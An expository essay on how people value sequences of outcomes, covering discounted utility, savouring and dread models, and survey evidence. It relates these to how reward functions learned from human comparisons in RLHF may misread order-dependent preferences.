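# Preferences over Sequences, Anticipation and Dread, and How to Specify Rewards for AI

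## Discounting, sequences and learned rewards: the basic ideas

Many choices involve several outcomes spread over time, such as a holiday and the working weeks before it, a course of treatment, or a salary over a career. People care about the order of these outcomes and the wait for each one, as well as the outcomes themselves. Economists have written about this since the 1830s. This now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers train many AI systems on a numerical reward that an algorithm infers from people's choices, and the usual way of inferring it takes little account of order.

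The standard economic model of choice over time is discounted utility, in which the value of a series of outcomes is the sum of their utilities, with less weight on the later ones. As Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) point out in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, a person who followed this model would always schedule the best event first, then the second best, and leave the worst for the end. Other things equal, they would also choose a falling standard of living over a rising one. Yet many people want the reverse, and in surveys most respondents put the better of two events last. People also postpone treats to look forward to them, and schedule dental appointments sooner to get them over with.

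### The discounted utility model

Take a series X with one outcome in each period: x₁ in the first, x₂ in the second, and so on. Its value is

V(X) = w(1)u(x₁) + w(2)u(x₂) + … = Σ w(t)u(xₜ)

where u(xₜ) is the utility of the outcome in period t and w(t) is the weight on that period. Economists usually add two assumptions. Impatience means that the weights fall as t grows. Constant discounting means that they fall by the same proportion each period, like compound interest run backwards.

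Suppose someone has two free weekends, one for a concert (utility 10) and one for clearing out the garage (utility 2). The first weekend has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.9. Going to the concert first gives a total of 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, while going second gives 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The gap of 0.8 is the difference between the weights times the difference between the utilities, so putting the better event first gives a higher total whenever the first weight is larger. Delaying a painful event also raises the total, because a utility of −10 this weekend counts as only −9 next weekend.

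The sum allows rising weights, which would put the concert last, but they can't account for the many people who save the better of two events for last and would still take a single treat sooner rather than later. Taking the treat sooner requires w(1) > w(2) and saving the better event for last requires w(2) > w(1), so, as Loewenstein and Prelec point out, no one set of weights can produce both preferences.

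The sum also builds in separability, the assumption that a period in which two series are identical cannot affect the choice between them. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, illustrate it with a woman choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant. If she ate Italian last night, that dinner is part of both possible series, so it adds the same amount to each sum and cancels out. Under the model, last night's dinner should therefore make no difference to tonight's choice, but for most people it plainly would.

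Adding up utilities has a second implication, which Frederick and colleagues distinguish from the restaurant case. Even if u measures well-being itself, the sum can't reflect a preference for one pattern of well-being over another. A steady month and a month of wild ups and downs count as equally good if their discounted totals match.

The economists who developed the discounted utility model acknowledged its limits. Paul Samuelson introduced it in a five-page article in 1937. Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that the article was mainly about measuring utility and dealt with choice over time only indirectly. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of discounted utilities, and he disavowed any link to welfare. He later conceded that yesterday's wine can affect how much a person wants wine today. Tjalling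 Koopmans derived the model from a set of axioms in 1960, but he too admitted that independence between periods was not very realistic. According to Frederick and colleagues, economists adopted the model because it was simple and resembled the compound interest formula, not because anyone had tested it. Departing from the model is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a person has made a mistake.

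### Savouring, dread and improvement

One reason to depart from the model is that people have feelings about future events while they wait for them. Anticipatory utility consists of savouring, the pleasure felt now from expecting a good event, and dread, the displeasure felt now from expecting a bad one. The idea is older than discounted utility. Jeremy Bentham counted the pleasures and pains of expectation among the ingredients of utility, and the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons thought they were the most important ones for understanding economic behaviour. *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (Loewenstein, 1987) brought them back into the modern theory, with everyday examples such as an expensive bottle of champagne that someone keeps for years.

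Loewenstein also distinguished discounting, which is caring less about utility because it comes later, from devaluing, which is placing a lower value on an outcome because it comes later. The distinction matters for anyone trying to infer preferences from choices. A person may discount all future pleasure and still pay more for a treat on Friday than for the same treat today, because they enjoy looking forward to it. An observer who recorded only prices and dates would wrongly conclude that this person had a negative discount rate.

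People who prefer improvement want the better outcomes in a given set to come later. Savouring and dread contribute to this preference, because keeping the best for last prolongs the savouring and getting the worst over with ends the dread. Loewenstein and Prelec list other sources. People adapt to what they have, so they experience a rising series as a run of gains and a falling one as a run of losses, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. The end of a series also tends to stand out in memory. A preference for improvement therefore does not always come from savouring or dread. Adaptation and memory for endings also differ from savouring and dread in having no obvious bearing on a single event, such as one dinner.

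### Experienced, remembered and decision utility

"Utility" has so far covered both what people feel and what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate the two, and add a third thing, what people remember:

- Experienced utility is how an episode feels while it lasts, moment by moment.
- Remembered utility is how the person judges the episode afterwards.
- Decision utility is the weight the episode gets in choice.

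Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. Their decision utility is therefore equal, though his experiences with them are very different. Anyone who learned what was good for him only from his choices would see no reason to throw the faulty toaster away.

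The distinction also matters for separability. Kahneman and colleagues reject separability for outcomes, because whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for a better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They defend it for feelings. If a record of someone's feelings already includes every effect of past and expected events, then adding up the record leaves nothing out. On their theory, the order of the moments has no value of its own, so a rising series is better than a falling one only if it contains more good feeling, for instance from savouring along the way.

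That conclusion is open to dispute. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) raises philosophical problems for both separability and the theory's neutrality about time. Anyone who thinks a life that improves is better than one that declines, even when both contain the same total feeling, must reject at least one of the theory's assumptions.

### Rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning trains an AI agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. For an agent learning to leave a maze, a designer might set the reward at −1 for every step before the exit, so that the shortest route has the highest total reward.

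That total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. When γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. The formula is discounted utility with rewards in place of utilities, and it has the same two features. First, reordering a fixed set of rewards changes the return only through discounting. Second, if two runs earn the same reward at the same step, that reward doesn't affect which run has the higher return.

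How much this rules out depends on what information the reward can use. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a reward the agent could compute from its most immediate experience, and contrasts it with a reward that can depend on the whole history. A history-dependent reward can express any preference over histories that satisfies the usual axioms of rational choice under risk. It does this by rewarding each step by the amount that step raises the utility of the history so far, but computing that amount can require a complete memory of the past.

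In the restaurant example, a Markov reward for eating Italian food tonight is the same whatever the woman ate last night, unless the state records last night's dinner. Designers can add such records to the state, so an additive, Markov reward is less restrictive than it looks. But the designers have to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and propose learning the reward from people instead. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. An algorithm adjusts an estimated reward function to fit the choices so far, the agent trains on the new estimate, and the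 cycle repeats. Developers of language models use a version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare written responses instead of clips.

The algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

where R(A) is the total reward in clip A, R(B) is the total in clip B, and β (beta) sets how reliably people pick the clip with the higher total. This is the logistic function. If the totals are equal, the formula gives each clip a 50% chance. The algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

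With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is the first item's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Setting each strength to the exponential of the item's reward gives the formula above. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

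Comparing clips by the total reward in each is a further assumption, called the partial return model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) call it the most common choice in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The main alternative, the regret model, compares clips by how far the behaviour in each falls short of the best available.

The error parameter β is part of a more general assumption called Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often but make random errors, with β setting the size of those errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same assumption can cover comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off. Suppose clip A's total is one point higher than clip B's. With β = 5 a person picks A about 99% of the time, with β = 1 about 73%, and with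 β = 0.1 about 52%. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either clip, and as β grows without limit, theporbability of picking A approaches 100%.

Choices alone cannot determine β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a known reward for calibration. The common formula sets β to 1. Christiano and colleagues added a second kind of error, a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

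Both kinds of error are random. Suppose two clips contain exactly the same states and actions in a different order, and a person picks the one that improves over time nine times out of ten. The partial return model with a Markov reward gives both clips the same total, so it predicts that the person will pick each one half the time. Changing β does not change this prediction, because β multiplies the difference between the totals, which is zero. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that leaving out discounting could amount to treating the person as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. They thought it would also be reasonable to infer the person's discount function. A discount function could fit someone who always gives later moments more weight, but not someone who wants a single treat soon and the better of two treats last.

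### Two questions

When people's choices depend on order and waiting, a learning algorithm might treat those choices as noise, and so learn less than it could from a perfectly consistent person. Or it might assign reward to the wrong things, such as an incidental feature of the scenes that tend to come last. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically treat β as a fixed measure of overall noise, even though people's departures from the assumed reward can be systematic.

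The second question is what an AI agent acting for a person should do with information about such preferences. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which cognitive biases can obscure. Their method uses a language model to estimate the probability that a choice reflects a bias, then lowers β for the suspect choices so that they count for less. One bias they discuss is hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate pull towards immediate rewards. They do not discuss savouring or a preference for improvement, but a language model that judged rationality by discounted utility would flag those too.

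Frederick and colleagues caution that people who depart from discounted utility do not generally regard their choices as errors, and need not be violating any principle they believe they should uphold. The kind of utility behind the choice also matters. If a woman enjoys looking forward to a concert for a week, an agent that moves it to tonight deprives her of that pleasure. If waiting would add nothing to her enjoyment and only make her remember the series more fondly, the argument for waiting has to rest on the value of the memory or on her right to decide.

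## Formal models of anticipation, dread and improvement

A week of looking forward to a concert can add more to a person's well-being than the delay takes away. Whether it does depends on how strongly they feel the event in advance, how fast that feeling fades with distance in time, and how steeply they discount the future. Loewenstein's 1987 model has a parameter for each of these and covers a single event that the person is certain will happen.

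### When waiting for a treat pays

Suppose the event starts at time T, lasts for a period L, and gives a constant utility U at every moment while it lasts. At an earlier time t, the person already feels some anticipation of it:

A(t) = (α/δ) × U × (1 − e^(−δL)) × e^(−δ(T − t))

Here α (alpha) is vividness, or how easily the person can imagine the event and take pleasure in the thought. δ (delta) is how quickly anticipation weakens with distance in time, so someone with a low δ savours even distant events. The function's shape comes from Jevons, who wrote that people look forward more intensely to a longer or more enjoyable holiday, and that the feeling grows faster and faster until the eve of departure.

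The model then discounts everything at an ordinary rate r, the anticipation as well as the event, and adds it up:

V(T) = U × [α(1 − e^(−δL))(e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ(δ − r)) + e^(−rT)(1 − e^(−rL)) / r]

The first term represents all the savouring between now and T, and the second represents the event itself. Loewenstein assumes δ is larger than r, because people prepare for distant events, such as retirement, long before they savour or dread them.

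Delay pays if V rises as T moves up from zero, which happens when

(α/δ)(1 − e^(−δL)) > 1 − e^(−rL)

The left side is the savouring gained from the first moment of delay, and the right side is the value lost by discounting the event for that extra moment. For a very brief event, 1 − e^(−δL) is approximately δL and 1 − e^(−rL) is approximately rL, so the condition reduces to αL > rL, or α > r. For an event that never ends, both exponentials go to zero and the condition becomes α > δ, which is harder to meet. People should therefore be most eager to postpone pleasures that are brief and easy to imagine. Loewenstein included a kiss from a film star in his survey for this reason, and on average his respondents would pay the most for it with a three-day delay.

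Suppose a brief treat is worth 1 today, with illustrative daily rates of r = 0.02, δ = 0.2 and α = 0.1. Because α exceeds r, some delay is better than none, and the best delay is about seven days.

| Delay | Event itself | Savouring | Total value | Daily discount rate an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 7 days | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 | −2.8% |
| 30 days | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.5% |
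| 60 days | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.3% |

With the same numbers, delay also pays for a week's holiday, but not for anything that lasts longer than about 35 days.

### Bad events and deadlines

For a bad event, U is negative and the curve turns upside down. In the example, a brief pain is worst when it is about seven days away, because dread has had time to build up and discounting has reduced the pain only a little. At a delay of about 22 days, the total is the same as with no delay, and it is better at longer delays.

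Someone who can put off the dentist for months will therefore do so. If the tooth has to come out within two weeks, the same person, with the same tastes and facing the same pain, wants it done today, because waiting the full two weeks would bring the total to −1.14 instead of −1. Loewenstein gives the example of people who put off the dentist for as long as they can, then ask for the first available appointment when they get a reminder card.

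Loewenstein also concludes that people will always defer a lasting harm, such as the loss of a leg. By the condition above, that holds only if α is no larger than δ. Someone who imagined the loss vividly enough would rather suffer even a permanent harm now than after a short delay.

A recent treatment simplifies the model. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, look for one rule that covers waiting in biology, economics and machine learning: wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, and act when the two rates become equal. They handle dread by charging a fixed cost κ (kappa) for each unit of time spent waiting. With r again as the discount rate, the total burden of a loss of size 1 due at time T is

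e^(−rT) + (κ/r)(1 − e^(−rT))

If κ is larger than r, the burden grows with every day of delay, so the person should take the loss at once. If κ is smaller than r, delay still helps, but less than it would without dread. The person then appears to discount losses less steeply than gains, a common experimental finding. With r = 0.05 and κ = 0.025, for instance, no delay can reduce the burden below half its original size. Savouring works the same way for gains.

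This formula is Loewenstein's model for a brief event with δ set to zero, and κ > r is the same threshold as α > r. But if δ is zero, people dread the dentist as much ten years ahead as on the night before. The turning point at 22 days and the best date for a treat both disappear. With the numbers used above, the value of a treat would climb from 1 towards 5 the longer the person put it off, so they would never take it. The simpler formula can explain why people seem to discount losses less than gains. But to explain the reminder card, or why someone delays a treat by days rather than for ever, a model needs feelings that are weaker the further away the event is. Researchers have fitted dread curves to people's choices about real pain, and those choices can help to decide between the two formulas.

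### What an observer would infer

The last column of the table quantifies the gap between discounting utility and devaluing an outcome. The person in the example discounts all utility at 2% a day, but an observer who ignored savouring would estimate the rate at −2.8% from the seven-day value and 1.3% from the sixty-day value. Savouring and dread both lower the estimate, most strongly at short and moderate delays, so estimates from short-term choices are the most biased.

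The size of the error also varies between goods. Loewenstein discusses a 1979 study in which Jerry Hausman inferred household discount rates from purchases of air conditioners, where buyers weigh the price against later electricity bills. The bills are small and mixed in with other charges, so people don't dread them much. Because anticipation does little to offset the discounting, the estimated rate is higher than it would be for something vivid. A rate estimated from air conditioner purchases therefore need not apply to holidays or surgery.

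Vividness can also change. Loewenstein describes American school districts that strapped learner drivers into a wheeled chair, ran it down a ramp to five miles an hour and stopped it abruptly to show them what a collision feels like. In his view, the students learned few new facts, but a distant risk became more vivid. If he is right, describing an option differently can change how much a person appears to discount it.

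In Tannira and Bettencourt's framework, a decision to wait depends only on the gap between the reward's growth rate and the person's discount rate, so slower growth has the same effect on the decision as a higher discount rate. They recommend that experimenters vary the two rates separately. For savouring and dread, that would mean changing how vivid an event is while keeping its date and quality fixed.

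### Putting a treat off again and again

When the seventh day arrives, the best date is again seven days away, so the person in the example has a reason to keep postponing the treat. Loewenstein calls this reverse time inconsistency, because such people break their plans by waiting too long, while economists had mostly studied people who give in to temptation too early. He mentions children who hoard their Hallowe'en sweets until they go stale, and adults who say they badly need a holiday but keep saving up their leave.

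He gives two reasons why this usually ends. Bookings and arrangements with other people make a plan hard to change. A person who has already broken one plan may also not believe the next, and people cannot savour an event they do not expect to happen.

The second reason matters a lot. If the person in the example postponed the treat every seven days and sincerely believed each new date, the savouring alone would add up to 2.65, more than double the 1.22 from waiting once and then enjoying the treat. Under the model, the best life would be one of endless, sincere and mistaken expectation. The equations don't rule this out, because they contain no term for what the person believes.

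### Feelings that depend on beliefs

In 2001 the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy included beliefs in the utility function. In their theory, psychological expected utility, people maximise expected utility, as in the standard theory of choice under risk, but utility depends on states of mind as well as physical outcomes. How a person feels today can depend on how likely they think different future outcomes are.

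This changes the value of information. Imagine a patient with a 25% chance of having an illness that no one can treat until next month. A test today would not alter any decision, so on the standard theory the patient should not care whether to take it. Suppose that a month of knowing they are ill would cause the patient 10 units of anxiety, and a month of knowing they are well would cause none. Testing today then causes 2.5 units on average. The anxiety caused by not knowing depends on how anxiety rises with the probability of illness. If even a slight doubt is upsetting, so that a 25% chance causes 5 units, the patient should take the test. If small risks cause little anxiety, so that a 25% chance causes 0.6 units, the patient is better off waiting.

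Caplin and Leahy also showed that anticipatory feelings can lead people to change their plans. A saver might hold safe bonds for years because owning shares would make them anxious. Just before they need the money, they have little time left to worry, so the higher average return on shares may look more attractive than it did. Unlike Loewenstein's model, the theory does not specify a functional form for anticipatory feelings, so it makes few definite predictions until someone measures or assumes one.

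### Improvement and even spreading

None of this yet explains why many people who would take a single treat early still save the better of two treats for last. The 1993 model of Loewenstein and Prelec deals with series directly. It compares each series with an even spread of the same total. For each period i out of n,

dᵢ = (i/n)(u₁ + … + uₙ) − (u₁ + … + uᵢ)

This is the utility that an even spread would have delivered by then, minus what the person has actually received. A positive d means that better things still lie ahead. The value of the series is

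V = Σu + βΣd + σΣ|d|

A person with a positive β likes improvement, and a person with a negative σ likes good things to be spread evenly. This β is unrelated to the error parameter in reward learning.

The sum of the d's is half the amount by which a crude measure of anticipation exceeds a similar measure of recollection. The anticipation measure multiplies each period's utility by the number of periods before it and adds up the results. The recollection measure does the same with the number of periods after it. Recollection therefore lowers the value of a series when β is positive, which would be odd if the model were adding up pleasures. The model makes more sense as a comparison between what lies ahead and what is already over.

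Loewenstein and Prelec apply the model to dinners on three successive weekends, where 0 is eating at home, 1 is a fancy French dinner and 2 is a lobster dinner. For (0, 1, 0), an even spread would have delivered a total of 1/3 by the end of the first weekend and 2/3 by the end of the second. The person has received a total of 0 and then 1, so d is 1/3 on the first weekend and −1/3 on the second. On the last weekend d is 0, as it is for every sequence.

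| Series | d₁ and d₂ | Sum of d | Sum ignoring signs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | −2/3, −1/3 | −1 | 1 | 1 − β + σ |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1/3, −1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 + (2/3)σ |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 + β + σ |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 + 2β + 2σ |

In their survey, most people preferred (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0), but a small majority preferred (1, 0, 2) to (0, 1, 2). Separability rules out this reversal because the third weekend is the same within each pair. In the 1993 model, the first preference requires β > σ/3, which is true whenever β is positive and σ is negative. The second requires β + σ > 2β + 2σ, or −σ > β, so a person who shows the reversal must care more about even spreading than about improvement.

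### A conflict inside the 1993 model

Loewenstein and Prelec also interpret the two parameters psychologically. When the terms are regrouped, each unit of positive d adds β + σ to the value and each unit of negative d subtracts β − σ. If people treat the even spread as a reference point and mind falling behind it more than they enjoy the opposite, as in loss aversion, then β > −σ > 0. In that case β + σ is positive, so (0, 1, 2) has a higher value than (1, 0, 2). The loss-aversion interpretation is therefore inconsistent with the reversal that the model was built to explain.

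The rest of the article does not resolve this. Its verbal explanation suggests that people reject (1, 0, 0) because it declines, whereas (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) both improve overall, so people are free to enjoy the French dinner early. This works only if a person dislikes decline but is indifferent to extra improvement, which means β equals −σ exactly. The two improving series would then tie, and something else, such as impatience, would have to break the tie.

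Loewenstein and Prelec fitted the model to the ratings that 52 museum visitors gave to series of five weekends, and looked for the pattern β > −σ > 0. They found it in 22 people, when chance would produce six or seven, and took this as support for the model. Yet the model predicts no reversal for any of the 22. With the average values, β = 0.28 and σ = −0.13, the model gives 3.15 for (1, 0, 2) and 3.30 for (0, 1, 2). The reported counts also imply that β + σ was positive for at least 27 of the 52. The mismatch does not refute the model, because the survey and the ratings came from different people, but loss aversion cannot explain the reversal.

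Discounting could allow the model to produce the reversal. In a more general version, Loewenstein and Prelec multiply each period's weight by an ordinary discount function. At the average values, the reversal then appears if utility loses more than 15% of its weight between the first weekend and the second. Someone strongly drawn to the coming weekend might discount that much, but it is very steep for a single week.

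Loewenstein had given a different explanation in 1987, one that doesn't require people to value spreading pleasures evenly for its own sake. He assumed that extra pleasure counts for less at a moment that is already pleasant. Looking forward to the lobster makes the second weekend pleasant even at home, so the French dinner adds more on the first. Without the lobster, the first two weekends are about equally dull, and being able to savour the French dinner in advance is a reason to wait for it.

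The 1993 model described the visitors' ratings better than discounting did. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, compared with 0.38 for a constant discount rate that could be positive or negative and 0.08 for one that had to be positive. The general version also helps explain the order of the two treats. With β at 0.28, a person saves the better one for last as long as discounting over the gap between them lowers a treat's value by less than about 25%. With a single treat, there is no series to improve, so only discounting applies and sooner is better.

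The model's weak point is that it has no rule for what counts as a series, so it cannot predict a choice until someone has decided whether the person sees the options as one. Any single dinner, for example, is part of a series of dinners, most of them at home. Loewenstein and Prelec found that mentioning the dinner at home made people more willing to wait for a restaurant dinner. They expect people to see a series when the events are similar and close together.

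### A rival model for money

Series of payments need a different model. In experiments with real payments, most people have preferred falling or constant series to rising ones, the opposite of what they choose for weekends. Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, argue that people weigh how much they will receive in total against how long it takes to accumulate. Their tradeoff model measures this time as an average of the payment dates, with each date weighted by the running total at that point.

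One example is a choice between $1,000 in two years and a split payment of $500 in one year and $500 in three years. The running totals for the split payment are $500 and $1,000, so its dates have weights of 1/3 and 2/3. If utility is proportional to money, its duration is 1 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 2.33 years, compared with 2 years for the single payment. The model ranks the single payment higher because the totals are equal and its duration is shorter. In two surveys, 71% of American respondents and 79% of British respondents chose the single payment. Discounting the money at any constant nonzero rate would rank the split payment higher.

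The model also explains why mentioning a zero payment can change people's choices. Describing "$100 today" as "$100 today and $0 in one year" makes people more willing to wait for a larger, later sum. The running total is now $100 at both dates, so the duration rises from zero to half a year and the early payment looks slower. Describing "$150 in one year" as "$0 today and $150 in one year" has no such effect, because today's running total is zero and so gets no weight.

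Scholten and colleagues compared the models on 26 choices by each of 520 British adults, using a statistical method that penalises needless flexibility. On average, the tradeoff model had a 54% probability of being the best account of a person's choices. Discounted utility had 17%, and two versions of the 1993 model had 16% and 12%. When they added a model of random choice, it came second, so many participants may have been guessing. Where the 1993 model fit best, it implied a dislike of improvement.

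In a further experiment, 239 students had a 1 in 40 chance of receiving one of their choices as campus food credit. The tradeoff model's lead over discounted utility narrowed to 36% against 29%. Scholten and colleagues suspect that the students cared less about the later payments because these would arrive close to the summer break, when many would be leaving.

Most people prefer $30 in two months to $10 today, but fewer choose to wait if both options also include $500 today. The model predicts that more people would wait, because the extra $500 cuts the duration of the patient option from two months to about one. To explain the result, Scholten and colleagues add the assumption that $510 and $500 look so alike that people pay more attention to the delay. The model also compares options without assigning a value to either. Scholten and colleagues warn against rearranging it to produce such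 values, because a series of only gains could then have a negative value.

Scholten and colleagues chose money partly because it avoids complications such as satiation and changing tastes. But people can save a payment or borrow against it, so they need not enjoy the money on the day it arrives. Loewenstein pointed out in 1987 that someone who can save and borrow at market rates should take the payments with the highest present value, whatever their own discount rate. Choices between payment plans are therefore poor evidence of whether the same people would rather have the better dinner last.

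## Surveys of hypothetical choices

People cannot save or borrow against events such as a dinner or a visit from friends, so surveys about such events avoid the main problem with payment plans. These surveys can also cover events no experimenter could arrange, such as the loss of a leg. But respondents do not get what they choose, most of the early samples had fewer than 100 people, and changing the form of the question can reverse the result.

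### Kisses, shocks and hamster cages

For the 1987 article, Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now to get a kiss from a film star of their choice, and the most they would pay to avoid a non-lethal electric shock. They gave a price for each of six dates, assuming the event was certain to happen. The table shows the average price as a multiple of the price for the immediate event.

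| Delay | Getting the kiss | Avoiding the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

The students also priced gains and losses of money, and those prices fell with delay, to between 21% and 68% of the immediate price after ten years. The price of avoiding the shock was still rising at ten years, which in Loewenstein's model requires dread that fades over years rather than days.

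The result for the kiss is fragile. Its standard error at three days was 0.49, so a few very high answers could have produced the average of 1.78. In *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, Hardisty (2011) reports asking 103 people at a Harvard laboratory the question. Only six would pay more for a kiss in three days than for one tonight, and only one person gave pleasurable anticipation as the reason.

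The evidence for dread is stronger. Loewenstein asked 37 people for the smallest immediate cash payment they would accept to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average they wanted $30 to do it within a week and $37 to do it in a year's time, and only two asked for less for the later date. Discounted utility predicts a lower price for the later job, though some of the extra $7 may be compensation for committing to a day they could not yet plan. Hardisty and colleagues asked 56 Michigan undergraduates about eating mealworms. About two-thirds would rather eat nine today than nine next week, and more than half of those would still choose today if waiting reduced the number to eight.

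### Dinners and an irritating aunt

The surveys about sequences come mainly from Loewenstein and Prelec. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between dinner at a fancy French restaurant and dinner at a local Greek one. The 82 who preferred the French restaurant then answered two more questions. When offered only the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. When asked to order a French and a Greek dinner, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second. Since only 20% had chosen to delay the French dinner on its own, at least 37% wanted it sooner when it was alone but later when it was paired with the Greek dinner, which is inconsistent with discounted utility.

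Another survey asked 48 visitors to a Chicago science museum to imagine two weekend trips to a city where they once lived. They had to spend one weekend with former colleagues they liked and the other with an irritating aunt who was a terrible cook. When the trips were this weekend and next weekend, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When the second trip was 26 weeks away, 52% did. When both trips were about six months away and a week apart, 83% did.

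Loewenstein and Prelec call this the magnet effect, because two events affect each other strongly when they are close together and weakly when they are far apart. They treat the 52% as a reversal, but 25 of the 48 people still put the aunt first. However, at least 18 people must have put the aunt first when the visits were on successive weekends and the friends first when the visits were half a year apart. Ordinary impatience matters more when the gap is long, because the order then decides whether someone sees their friends now or in six months.

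These answers may not depend on the events forming a series. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) point out in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* that people might want to get the aunt's visit over with even if it were the only event.

A cleaner test of separability is whether adding a later lobster dinner changes when people schedule a French dinner. Of the 37 undergraduates in Loewenstein's survey, 84% postponed the French dinner when they would be eating at home on the third weekend, but 43% did when they would be having the lobster dinner that weekend. (The 1993 article gives 46%, a difference of one person.) Loewenstein and Prelec repeated the test with 51 museum visitors and five weekends. The visitors could have the French dinner on the first or third weekend, and the lobster dinner, if there was one, was on the fifth. Adding the lobster dinner cut the share who postponed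 the French dinner from 88% to 49%. The extra weekends at home rule out the explanation that people care only about changes from one weekend to the next.

The majority for eating the French dinner early was only 26 people to 25 in the museum survey. The evidence against separability is much stronger, because at least about two in five people in each sample changed their answer. The usual reward-learning formula, with rewards that depend only on the dinner itself, predicts no change. An algorithm using this formula could fit the drop to about half only by treating the answers to the lobster question as almost pure noise.

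Loewenstein and Prelec also gave 101 museum visitors two imaginary coupons, each for a dinner for two worth up to $100, and asked when they would use them. The median date for the second dinner was 8 weeks away with no deadline, 12 weeks away with a four-month deadline and 26 weeks away with a two-year deadline. (The article does not give the unit, but weeks fit the deadlines.) A deadline only removes options, so it should not make anyone wait longer. Loewenstein and Prelec propose that people spread treats over whatever period they have in mind, and that a two-year deadline suggests a longer period than they would otherwise consider. If so, the chosen date alone does not show how patient someone is.

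### Wages and other money

The best-known result about money comes from a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman, which Frederick and Loewenstein describe. In it, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total, but the falling one has the higher present value because it pays more of the money earlier.

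People choose more steeply rising payments when the money is described as wages than when it is described as lottery winnings. Duffy, Smith and Woods (2015) tested this in *How does the preference for increasing payments depend on the size*. They asked 384 students to choose among six payment plans with equal totals over six years, numbered from 1 (constant) to 6 (the steepest rise). The money was described either as wages or as a share of a relative's lottery win. Across five payment levels, from $17,000 to $97,000 a year, the average choice was between 2.8 and 3.2 for wages and between 2.2 and 2.6 for lottery money. This may be because a rising salary, unlike a rising lottery payout, feels like progress in a career.

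When money has no label, people can show the opposite of a preference for improvement. In an experiment at a Chinese university, 82% of students chose 200 yuan in 26 weeks over 300 yuan in 52 weeks. For another group, the earlier option also included 5 yuan in week 25, which made it worth more and turned it into a rising series. Only 48.5% of that group chose the earlier option, although a general preference for improvement should have made it more popular.

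### Letting people build the series

Apart from the coupon survey, all the surveys of series so far asked people to choose between ready-made options. Frederick and Loewenstein suspected that this draws attention to whether a series improves or gets worse, so they asked people to build their own. One hundred people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh spread 30 films, 30 half-hour massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spread 20 headaches, 20 massages and 20 sushi dinners over five years. In the table, an improving series has more of the good things late or more of the headaches early.

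| Group and event | Declining | Flat | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors: films | 19% | 55% | 26% |
| Jurors: massages | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| Jurors: headaches | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| Students: headaches | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Students: massages | 27% | 61% | 12% |
| Students: sushi dinners | 37% | 55% | 8% |

About half of the series were flat, except for the students' headaches, which most students wanted to have early. The jurors put an average of 6.4 headaches in the first year, 5.8 in the last and about three in each year in between, which suggests that some wanted to have them early and others wanted to put them off for as long as possible.

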